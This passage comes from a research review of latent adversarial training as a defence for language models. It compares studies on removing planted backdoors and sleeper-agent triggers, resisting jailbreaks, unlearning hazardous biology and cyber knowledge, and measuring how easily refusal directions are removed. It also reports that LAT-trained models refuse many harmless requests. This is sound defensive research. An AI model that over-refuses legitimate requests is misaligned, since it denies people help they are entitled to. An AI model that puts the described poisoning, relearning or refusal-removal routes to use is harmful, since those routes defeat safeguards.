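### Unknown triggers, roughly known behaviour

Sheshadri and colleagues got much more consistent results by aiming the adversary at a specific kind of bad behaviour. They used five language models in which another team had planted backdoors, through human feedback training, for a competition on finding triggers. Each model was normally helpful and harmless but complied with harmful requests when the prompt contained its trigger.

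Each model was trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), either alone or with latent adversarial training (LAT), for 1,024 steps on batches of 16. The adversary perturbed hidden activations to make the model give harmful answers taken from an ordinary preference dataset, and it had no access to the trigger.

In some runs they also added guessed triggers to the prompts. A team in the competition had reconstructed these, so the runs simulate the situation of a developer whose testers have nearly found the real trigger.

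The table gives the average safety score of the answers when the real trigger was present. A separate model assigned the scores, and higher scores mean safer answers.

| Trigger | Before | DPO | DPO with LAT | DPO, guessed triggers | DPO with LAT, guessed triggers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SpyL4bb | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 | 0.59 | 3.38 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 | −4.04 | 0.69 |
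| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 | −4.41 | 2.97 |
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.90 | −8.71 | 2.66 | −4.18 | 3.75 |

Adding LAT helped far more than adding guessed triggers. With the fifth trigger, CalatheaOrnata, DPO alone made the backdoor slightly stronger, with a score of −12.71.

These scores have no natural unit, so it helps to compare them with the same model's score without the trigger. If the backdoor were gone, the trigger would make no difference. The trigger SpyL4bb originally lowered the score by 8.4 points, but by only 1.1 after DPO with LAT. For GlobalWarmingIsReal!, the effect fell from 11.4 points to 1.5. For ILoveAppleJuice, it fell only from 8.0 to 3.9, so about half of the trigger's effect remained. DPO alone slightly increased that trigger's effect, to 8.2 points, because it made the model safer without the trigger but hardly changed it with the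 trigger.

LAT reduced general ability only slightly. MMLU scores were about 46.5% after DPO and 45.7% to 46.0% after DPO with LAT. Sheshadri and colleagues reported a loss of under one percentage point. That is true of all five models without guessed triggers, but with guessed triggers the model for GlobalWarmingIsReal! fell 2.3 points, from 46.4% to 44.1%.

Sheshadri and colleagues show that LAT can largely remove a backdoor when the developer doesn't know the trigger but knows roughly what the backdoor makes the model do. This is useful, because DPO on the same data mostly failed, and anyone releasing a chatbot already knows that it shouldn't help with harmful requests. But the finding is narrower than their claim that the results suggest LAT "is a solution to the 'Sleeper Agent' problem".

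But much of the problem in *Sleeper Agents* was finding out what the hidden behaviour was. One of the models wrote insecure code, and an adversary guided by examples of rude or dangerous conversation wouldn't target that. BEEAR's shared perturbation did remove a backdoor of this kind, but it relied on data from the pool used to plant it. Sheshadri and colleagues didn't test LAT on the sleeper-agent models. Casper and colleagues' untargeted experiments are closer to the case where nobody knows the behaviour, and there LAT won on one dataset and lost on the other.

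### How activation perturbation ranks in newer comparisons

In 2026, two teams used BEEAR as a baseline for their own methods. Neither tested LAT with a separate perturbation for each prompt, so their results apply to it only as far as it shares BEEAR's strengths and weaknesses.

Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, planted backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that stopped it from refusing harmful requests. One backdoor was triggered by a random string, another by requests in Shakespearean English, and a third by a particular sentence structure. The table gives the share of 99 triggered requests that the model didn't refuse, and the range of its helpfulness scores (out of 10) on ordinary questions.

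| Defence | Random string | Shakespearean style | Sentence structure | Helpfulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 83.8% | 92.9% | 77.8% | 5.0 to 5.3 |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 57.6% | 87.9% | 24.2% | 5.3 to 5.4 |
| CROW | 75.8% | 90.9% | 76.8% | 4.9 to 5.3 |
| BEEAR | 8.1% | 58.6% | 16.2% | 1.6 to 4.7 |
| Dummy backdoor | 1.0% | 7.1% | 2.0% | 5.2 to 5.4 |

BEEAR was the most effective of the five existing defences against every trigger, including two that the table leaves out. It also had the lowest helpfulness score each time. It did best against the random string, but left the model nearly useless, with a helpfulness score of 1.6. Different settings might have preserved more of the model's ability, but a developer who didn't know the trigger would have had trouble finding them.

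Iwahana and colleagues' own method performed best. They plant a second backdoor with a trigger they know, then train the model to refuse when that trigger appears. This also removes most of the unknown backdoor, apparently because the two work in similar ways. From the middle layers upwards, triggers of the same type moved the activations in nearly the same direction, with cosine similarities of 0.8 to 1.0, compared with 0.6 to 0.8 for triggers of different types.

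These measurements support the idea behind BEEAR and targeted LAT that training against one route to a harmful behaviour can block others. They also suggest a limit, because removing a dummy backdoor that produced insults did not reliably remove an unknown one that produced answers to harmful requests.

BEEAR did much worse in a comparison that varied how the attacker poisons the data. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (Zeng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes dirty-label from clean-label attacks. In a dirty-label attack on a film review classifier, the attacker adds a trigger word to negative reviews and changes their labels to positive. In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the word only to reviews that are already positive. Every label is correct, but the model still learns to associate the word with positive reviews.

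On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, averaged over three datasets and three types of trigger, BEEAR reduced the success rate of dirty-label backdoors to 17.3%. CROW reduced it to 15.6%, and two other defences left rates of 59.9% and 91.7%. Against clean-label backdoors, the average success rate was about 90% with BEEAR and about 95% with no defence. RepGuard, which did worst against dirty-label backdoors, did best against clean-label ones, at 30.6%. BEEAR's failure extended beyond classifiers, since one of the datasets consisted of harmful requests that Sheshadri and colleagues had released.

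To find out why, Zeng, Niu and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which break an activation vector into a larger set of features that are easier to interpret. They compared each feature in a clean and a poisoned model, with and without the trigger. One feature in a dirty-label model averaged 14.1 when the poisoned model read the trigger and 0.4 or 0.5 in the other three cases. This feature closely resembles the isolated switch in Jermyn's argument for LAT.

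In three dirty-label attacks on Gemma-2-9B, 91 of the 180 most influential features behaved like this, compared with only 38 in three clean-label attacks. Most of the others were either already active on ordinary text or had changed in the poisoned model whether or not the trigger was present. A clean-label backdoor seems to be spread over features that the model also uses for other things, which could make it harder for one shared perturbation to imitate. This is a plausible explanation for BEEAR's failure, but the feature counts alone don't establish it.

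CROW came first on dirty labels in this comparison but was nearly useless in Iwahana and colleagues' tests, so rankings from a single set-up aren't very reliable. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey that includes new runs of BEEAR, also found that BEEAR's success against backdoors that make a model refuse harmless requests depended on the model. The survey also cites evidence that an attack called EmbedX, which limits how much its trigger disturbs the model, is considerably harder for BEEAR to remove.

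Other recent work follows the dummy-backdoor approach without comparing it with activation perturbation. In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) plant two known backdoors, pull their activations together at the last layer and then retrain the model to answer normally. They assume no knowledge of the hidden backdoor's trigger or behaviour, and report an average attack success rate of 4.4% after retraining. This is more encouraging than Iwahana and colleagues' result with insults, and the extra step of pulling the activations together may explain some of the difference.

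In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) tested eight backdoors with different effects, removing them one at a time. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing a backdoor that switched the output to German also suppressed one that switched it to French. Removing either of these hardly affected backdoors that made the model write a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB". Training on the same amount of clean text, with no trigger, left the backdoors intact.

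### Planted triggers and unplanned behaviour

A model might develop a rare harmful behavior that nobody planted, such as giving careless medical advice when a question contains several spelling mistakes. The results above are relevant to such a model only if planted backdoors work enough like accidental ones.

There are good reasons to think that results on planted triggers might carry over to accidental ones. In both cases, the model behaves well on all the data the developer has, and the developer doesn't know what condition makes it misbehave. Planted triggers also seem to use mechanisms the model already has. Bouger and colleagues cite earlier work that found the attention heads responding to a planted language-switching trigger largely overlap with those that normally handle the output language. If a planted trigger makes a chatbot answer harmful requests by suppressing its ordinary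 refusal mechanism, an accidental trigger probably has to do the same. Training that makes refusal harder to suppress should then help against both. A planted trigger may even be the harder test, since an attacker trains it until it works nearly every time, while an accidental one may be much weaker.

The first objection is that the planted examples are artificial. Casper and colleagues repeated one mislabelled sentence 250 times, and the competition models reacted to strings like SpyL4bb that hardly ever occur in real text. This can produce an unusually isolated mechanism, which is the kind an adversary perturbing activations is best placed to find. Accidental habits are probably more like clean-label backdoors, which models learn from correctly labelled data. For example, if the training data happen to contain worse answers to badly spelled questions, the model learns a real pattern even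 though nothing is mislabelled. BEEAR hardly affected clean-label backdoors, and LAT had almost no advantage over adversarial training on pixels when the image triggers were natural features.

Deception is an even harder case. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that *Sleeper Agents* doesn't show that deployed models become deceptive on their own. A model that did might react to its judgement that nobody was checking its work, which could depend on many small clues instead of one keyword. None of the planted triggers in these experiments depends on such a judgement.

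The objections seem stronger for behaviours nobody has thought of than for a loss of refusal. Sheshadri and colleagues' results are fairly good evidence that targeted LAT would help with a chatbot that might stop refusing under some unknown condition, because the adversary can target the relevant behaviour whatever the condition is. A developer who hadn't thought of the careless medical advice would have to use an untargeted adversary. The closest evidence for that case is Casper and colleagues' Llama-2 experiments, in which the choice of ordinary training text decided whether LAT did better or worse than perturbing the embeddings, and some settings made the hidden behaviour stronger.

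## Testing on jailbreaks and removed knowledge

A developer defending against jailbreaks knows which behaviour to prevent but not how an attacker will elicit it. The same is true when a developer removes dangerous knowledge from a model and someone else tries to recover it. Both problems therefore suit a targeted adversary, and Sheshadri and colleagues tested LAT on both in 2024.

### Jailbreaks against Llama-2 and Llama-3

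Sheshadri and colleagues used language models to write their training data. Mistral-7B wrote harmful requests without jailbreaks, and the researchers grouped similar requests and kept one from each group. Zephyr-7B, a model trained mainly to be helpful, wrote the harmful answers, and Llama-2-7B-chat wrote the refusals.

The researchers then trained Llama-2-7B-chat in four ways. They used ordinary refusal training for one version and R2D2, the compute-intensive method based on adversarial suffixes, for another. In the other two versions, an adversary perturbed either the embeddings alone or the embeddings and four hidden layers.

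They tried six attacks on each version: undisguised harmful requests, prefilled answers, PAIR, GCG suffixes, many-shot prompts combined with GCG, and AutoPrompt, an older method that, like GCG, uses gradients to search for adversarial tokens. They used StrongReject, an automated grader that runs on GPT-4o, to judge whether each answer gave real help. The table leaves out undisguised requests, which almost never worked on any version of Llama-2. MT-Bench measures the quality of answers to open-ended questions, here on a scale from 0 to 1.

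| Training of Llama-2 | MMLU | MT-Bench | Prefilled answer | PAIR | AutoPrompt | GCG | Many-shot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 46.4% | 0.633 | 27.7% | 17.7% | 8.2% | 16.8% | 20.8% |
| Refusal training | 45.6% | 0.632 | 10.6% | 12.2% | 11.1% | 21.0% | 10.2% |
| R2D2 | 44.1% | 0.569 | 7.3% | 6.5% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 2.6% |
| Perturbed embeddings | 44.8% | 0.622 | 4.3% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.9% | 0.0% |
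| Perturbed embeddings and hidden layers | 45.4% | 0.586 | 2.9% | 2.5% | 0.6% | 0.7% | 0.0% |

LAT (last row) did as well as R2D2 against GCG, even though only R2D2's training included GCG suffixes. It did better than R2D2 against prefilled answers, PAIR and many-shot prompts. This is good evidence that training on perturbed activations can protect a model against text attacks that its training didn't include.

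LAT also took much less computation than R2D2. Counted in passes through the network, LAT took 9 times as much computation as refusal training, and R2D2 took 6,558 times as much. These counts exaggerate the practical difference between LAT and R2D2, because a graphics processor can run many of R2D2's passes in parallel. R2D2 took about 36 times as many processor hours as LAT.

On Llama-2, perturbing the embeddings alone gave most of the protection. Perturbing the hidden layers too lowered the success rates of prefilled answers and PAIR further, but by less than the variation between training runs. Among the attacks, only GCG's success rate fell by somewhat more than that variation, from 1.9% to 0.7%. The MT-Bench score fell by much more than its variation between runs, from 0.622 to 0.586. Both versions used 9 units of compute, presumably because one backward pass gives the gradients at every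 attacked layer.

In the earlier comparison with untargeted training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained with LAT resisted prefilled answers and PAIR much better than the model with refusal training alone, but scored slightly lower on MMLU. No Llama-3 model was trained with embedding perturbations alone, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from perturbing deeper layers. Later comparisons with CAT, which perturbs only embeddings, gave conflicting results. Le and colleagues found that PAIR succeeded against a CAT-trained Llama-3 26% of the time and against a LAT-trained one 2% of the time, but in Yu and colleagues' tests, CAT did slightly better than LAT against PAIR. CAT also uses different data and losses, so neither comparison isolates the effect of which layers are perturbed.

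The success rates depend heavily on the grader. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated the analysis with HarmBench's grader, which counted many more answers as harmful. Many-shot attacks on the original Llama-2 succeeded 94.9% of the time under this grader, compared with 20.8% under StrongReject, and PAIR attacks on the original Llama-3 succeeded 54.0% of the time instead of 8.9%. Even StrongReject may count too many answers as harmful. After reading answers by hand, the researchers estimated that in some cases most of the attacks it marked as successful were false positives. The methods compared similarly under both graders, so the comparisons are more reliable than the rates.

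The researchers also tried to jailbreak the LAT-trained Llama-3 by hand. They found this relatively difficult, but some simple approaches still worked, including one that presented a harmful request as curiosity about history.

### Forgetting Harry Potter

Unlearning tries to remove knowledge from a model instead of training it to refuse. Eldan and Russinovich developed a method to make Llama-2 forget the Harry Potter books by training it on passages rewritten to replace distinctive details with generic ones. Sheshadri and colleagues strengthened this method by also training the model to do badly on the original text, then added LAT.

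To measure how much knowledge of the Harry Potter books remained in the model, the researchers gave it prompts related to the books and had GPT-4 grade each continuation from 0 to 3. A continuation with a detail found only in Harry Potter got a 3, which counted as 1 point. One with typical themes, such as wizards, got a 2, which counted as 0.2 points. Lower grades counted as zero, and the familiarity score is the average number of points per continuation. If one continuation in ten got a 3 and two got a 2, the score would be 0.14.

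| Prompts | Original Llama-2 | Unlearning | Unlearning with LAT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 0.533 | 0.042 | 0.027 |
| Translated into Spanish | 0.683 | 0.038 | 0.012 |
| With a plea for help remembering the books | 0.463 | 0.066 | 0.034 |

Ordinary unlearning accounted for most of the drop in familiarity. LAT's advantage was clearest on the Spanish prompts, where it cut the remaining familiarity by about two thirds, and on the plea, where it cut it by about half. The Spanish result is encouraging because unlearning often fails to carry over to another language. LAT also caused the small drop in MMLU mentioned earlier.

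### Dangerous knowledge and relearning

Sheshadri and colleagues next tried to remove knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. They trained Zephyr-7B to forget documents on these subjects, adding LAT to two unlearning methods: gradient ascent, which lowers the probability the model assigns to the documents, and RMU, which scrambles the model's activations on them. They then tested the model on multiple-choice questions from WMDP, where guessing gives a score of 25%.

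The researchers also tested how easily the model could relearn the removed knowledge. They fine-tuned it repeatedly on two of the forgotten documents, for up to 20 steps, and recorded its best score along the way. Anyone with a model's weights can do this kind of relearning, so it matters most for open-weight models.

| Method | MMLU | Biology | Cyber | Biology after relearning | Cyber after relearning |
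| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 59.9% | 62.5% | 43.2% | – | – |
| Gradient ascent | 48.0% | 37.4% | 30.1% | 63.0% | 42.2% |
| Gradient ascent with LAT | 56.6% | 26.9% | 29.6% | 55.4% | 40.0% |
| RMU | 59.2% | 31.9% | 28.4% | 50.3% | 35.0% |
| RMU with LAT | 58.0% | 25.0% | 24.4% | 43.0% | 31.0% |

Before relearning, LAT improved both methods. With gradient ascent, the model forgot more of the biology and kept much more of its general ability. With RMU, its biology scores fell to the level of guessing, but it lost 1.2 percentage points on MMLU and 2.1 on AGIEval, a test based on human exams.

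Relearning reversed much of the drop in scores. RMU alone had lowered the biology score by 30.6 points, and relearning restored 18.4 of them, or 60%. RMU with LAT had lowered it by 37.5 points, and relearning restored 18.0, or 48%. Averaged over both unlearning methods and both subjects, relearning restored 74.7% of the lost points without LAT and 59.9% with it.

In Sheshadri and colleagues' table, relearning restored about as many points on average with LAT (15.9) as without it (15.7). This suggests a weaker conclusion than theirs, which was that LAT makes models more resistant to relearning. The LAT models regained a smaller percentage of their lost points only because they had lost more. They scored about 5.5 points lower than the other models before relearning and about 5.3 points lower afterwards, so LAT kept most of its advantage. The scores after relearning also varied a lot between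 runs, especially for RMU on biology.

The fast recovery shows that much of the knowledge was still in the model's weights. Two documents can't contain the answers to hundreds of varied biology questions, so the extra training must have restored access to existing knowledge. The researchers hoped that LAT would remove the internal mechanisms behind unwanted behaviour, but acknowledged that their results don't yet confirm this. For dangerous knowledge, the relearning results are evidence against complete removal.

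### How LAT changes refusal inside the model

With refusal, too, the question is whether LAT changes how a model recognises harmful requests or only what it says in response. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) compared three versions of Llama-2-7B-chat: the released model, one trained further on perturbed embeddings, and one trained further with Casper and colleagues' LAT at layer 4.

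The researchers paired 100 harmful instructions with 100 harmless ones and calculated the difference between the activations in each pair. They then used singular value decomposition to find the directions that account for most of the variation in these differences. In the released model, the main direction accounted for 49% of the variation and the next for 5%. Training on perturbed embeddings gave similar figures, 44% and 5%. After LAT, the figures were 54% and 20%, so the two directions together accounted for about three quarters of the variation.

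Abbas and colleagues had expected the opposite, that perturbing hidden layers would spread refusal over many directions and so make it harder to disable by removing one of them.

To test this, they removed each model's own refusal direction from its activations and gave the model 520 harmful requests. The LAT model still refused 16.9% of them, the released model 20.4% and the embedding-trained model 38.1%. The paper describes LAT as notably worse than the released model, but the difference is only 18 requests and the confidence intervals overlap. The embedding-trained model's lead is much too large to be due to chance.

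In that test, the researchers attacked each model with its own refusal direction, so the attacks differed. When they used the same direction on all three, the LAT model held up slightly better than the others, though they don't consider this improvement conclusive. The direction taken from the LAT model did the most damage to every model. LAT therefore seems to have made the refusal direction easier to measure accurately, which helps anyone who wants to remove it, rather than making refusal itself weaker. A developer who releases a LAT-trained version of an open-weight model could also be helping attackers remove refusal from the original.

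The concentration into two directions doesn't fully explain this result. Removing one direction should leave most of the other in place, and the second direction carries much more of the variation in the LAT model than in the other two models. The experiment covers only one old model and an untargeted adversary, but Yu and colleagues found a similar result when they tested targeted LAT on Llama-3, where removing the refusal direction worked more often against LAT than against CAT.

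### Attacks that still get through

*Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, from October 2026, includes new tests of targeted LAT on three models. The scores for the first four attacks run from 0 to 100 and measure how much harmful help the answers gave. The last column is the share of harmless requests from OR-Bench that the model refused. Each cell gives the figures before and after LAT.

| Model | GCG | TAP | Other languages | Request hidden in code | Harmless requests refused |
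| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.9 → 6.9 | 34.3 → 17.7 | 15.8 → 6.4 | 23.3 → 19.9 | 5.6% → 21.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 29.8 → 4.5 | 21.2 → 7.8 | 10.0 → 4.2 | 22.3 → 19.2 | 10.0% → 38.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 63.3 → 9.7 | 65.5 → 19.3 | 34.5 → 11.3 | 25.9 → 22.8 | 1.2% → 4.7% |

LAT cut the GCG score by about 85% on every model and also helped against requests in other languages. But it lowered the score for requests hidden in programming tasks by only 12% to 15%. Three other defences, including Yu and colleagues' refusal-feature training, had almost the same weakness.

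The paper attributes this to the narrow range of failures in their training. Its own adversary gets a higher reward when its many directions change the model's behaviour in different ways. Some of the resulting answers are in another language, some are in code and some involve role-play. Training against them lowered the code attack's score to between 6 and 9.

An experiment on Qwen2.5-7B supports this explanation. Training against 64 very different directions protected the model as well as training against all 512, and both worked better than training against one direction aimed at a fixed answer. But that single direction is a poor approximation of standard LAT, because Sheshadri and colleagues' adversary finds a separate perturbation for every prompt and token. The experiment is therefore better evidence that variety helps than that standard LAT is flawed.

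Hu and colleagues found that a LAT-trained Llama-3-8B resisted familiar attacks such as GCG and PAIR, but a newer attack called Inpainting succeeded against it 94% of the time. Inpainting succeeded 77% of the time against the model trained with MixAT, which perturbs paraphrased requests. A low success rate on the six attacks from 2024 is therefore weak evidence that a model will resist a different kind of attack.

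### A defence that leaves the weights alone

*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, from February 2026, compares LAT with CC-Delta, a defence that works while the chatbot is running. CC-Delta starts from pairs of prompts that contain the same harmful request, once on its own and once inside a jailbreak. A statistical test picks out the sparse-autoencoder features that the jailbreak changes consistently, and the defence adds a fixed vector at one layer to push those features back.

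The researchers tested 12 published jailbreaks, along with PAIR, on four models. On Llama-3.1-8B, CC-Delta was about as safe as LAT and left the model much more useful. On Qwen2.5-7B and two Gemma models, LAT reached a higher level of safety than CC-Delta could. A developer can adjust the strength of CC-Delta at any time, whereas changing the balance between safety and usefulness with LAT requires retraining the model.

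The researchers say the comparison isn't like-for-like because LAT had about twice as much training data. Other differences favoured CC-Delta. Its features came from five of the jailbreaks in the test, while LAT's training included none. The researchers also chose CC-Delta's layer separately for three of the four models but used one LAT setting for all of them. Better tuning of LAT might have avoided some of the damage to Llama-3.1.

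### Whether LAT makes models less useful

In May 2026, Le and colleagues argued that LAT needs far too much data and badly damages a model's usefulness. Their most striking evidence comes from Llama-2, where their results differ greatly from the original results.

| Llama-2-7B-chat | Sheshadri: before LAT | Sheshadri: after LAT | Le: before LAT | Le: after LAT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | 46.4% | 45.4% | 46.4% | 43.8% |
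| MT-Bench | 0.633 | 0.586 | 0.632 | 0.189 |
| Harmless requests | 97.6% | 96.2% | 78% | 13% |

The two papers used different sets of harmless requests, and they ran MT-Bench differently. Sheshadri and colleagues asked one question at a time, while Le and colleagues averaged the scores for a first question and a follow-up. This difference in MT-Bench scoring can't explain the gap, because the LAT model scored only 0.238 on the first questions alone. A possible cause is the system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation. Le and colleagues list a long one for the LAT baseline, with repeated instructions to be safe, and it may have made an already cautious model refuse nearly everything.

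Whatever the cause, the LAT version of Llama-2 was close to useless in the newer tests. Its near-perfect resistance to jailbreaks there does not count in LAT's favor, because the model rarely answered any request, harmful or not.

The criticism is more justified for Llama-3. The LAT model scored 61.3% on MMLU in both papers, so they may well have tested the same weights. The 2024 experiments included no mathematics test, so they could not have revealed the large drop on GSM8K that Le and colleagues found. On MT-Bench, however, the LAT model scored 0.763, higher than Le and colleagues' own model at 0.734.

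Newer results suggest that LAT doesn't have to harm mathematics this much. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* reports that LAT lowered Llama-3's average score on three tests, including GSM8K, from 63.9 to 61.9. A 29.6-point drop on GSM8K would have lowered the average by almost 10 points, unless the other two scores had risen a lot. The earlier model's loss therefore probably came from how it was trained, and a developer could catch it by testing mathematics as well as general knowledge.

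Unnecessary refusals are a more consistent problem. Sheshadri and colleagues reported that their Llama-3 model complied with 99.8% of harmless requests, but it refused nearly all the harmless requests in Le and colleagues' test, and a LAT-trained Llama-3 refused 38.4% in the October test. These figures can all be right because the tests used different requests. Sheshadri and colleagues' requests resembled harmful ones only in style, while OR-Bench's are close to harmful ones in meaning, and Le and colleagues used its hardest subset. LAT would probably cause noticeably more refusals for a nurse asking about dangerous drug doses, but probably not for someone asking for a recipe.

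LAT's data requirement, which Le and colleagues object to, is less of a burden than the amount suggests. The ordinary examples come from an existing collection of chatbot conversations, and language models wrote the harmful ones, so neither requires much human work. They report that LAT takes 45 to 90 minutes to train, compared with 5 to 10 for their method. LAT may also work with far less data. The set-up in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* lists 1,000 harmful requests and 2,000 harmless ones, and if the LAT baseline used the same data, that was enough to cut the GCG score by 85%.

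### Larger models, reasoning models and agents

All the models that Sheshadri and colleagues trained have fewer than 10 billion weights, as do those in the later LAT comparisons described above. Hu and colleagues tested a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B. Their method was much more robust than the alternatives on that model, but it combines perturbations with newly generated prompts, so the result is weak evidence about LAT alone.

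The computation LAT requires is unlikely to keep developers from using it on larger models. Training a model with 70 billion weights for 500 steps, on batches of 16 examples with 512 tokens each, would process about 4.1 million tokens. At the earlier figure of 43.5 operations per weight per token from *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training*, this would take about 1.2 × 10^19 operations. A processor that performs 400 trillion operations per second would need under nine hours, although a model of that size would have to be spread over several processors. Finding good settings would require repeated runs, but a large developer could easily afford them.

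A literature search found no studies of LAT on reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Qwen3-8B, one of the models in the later personality-statement experiments, has an optional reasoning mode, but those experiments were about refusals and general ability. Results from ordinary chatbots may not carry over to reasoning models. In standard targeted LAT, the adversary perturbs only the prompt's hidden activations, and the model learns to refuse immediately. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens between the prompt and its answer, and that reasoning could lead it toward or away from a harmful answer.

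Agents use software tools to carry out tasks, and a harmful task can consist of steps that each look ordinary, so there may be no single request to refuse. Agents also read web pages and files that may contain hostile instructions. The closest evidence comes from the *SecPO* experiments on such instructions, where adding embedding-space attacks to the training made Llama-3.1-8B slightly more vulnerable to them.

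The experiments in this section are research on open-weight models, not developers' accounts of using LAT in products. Sheshadri and colleagues did put their LAT-trained Llama-3 online so that anyone could try to jailbreak it. They described it as a demonstration of a single technique and said that a product would need to combine LAT with other defences to be as robust as possible.
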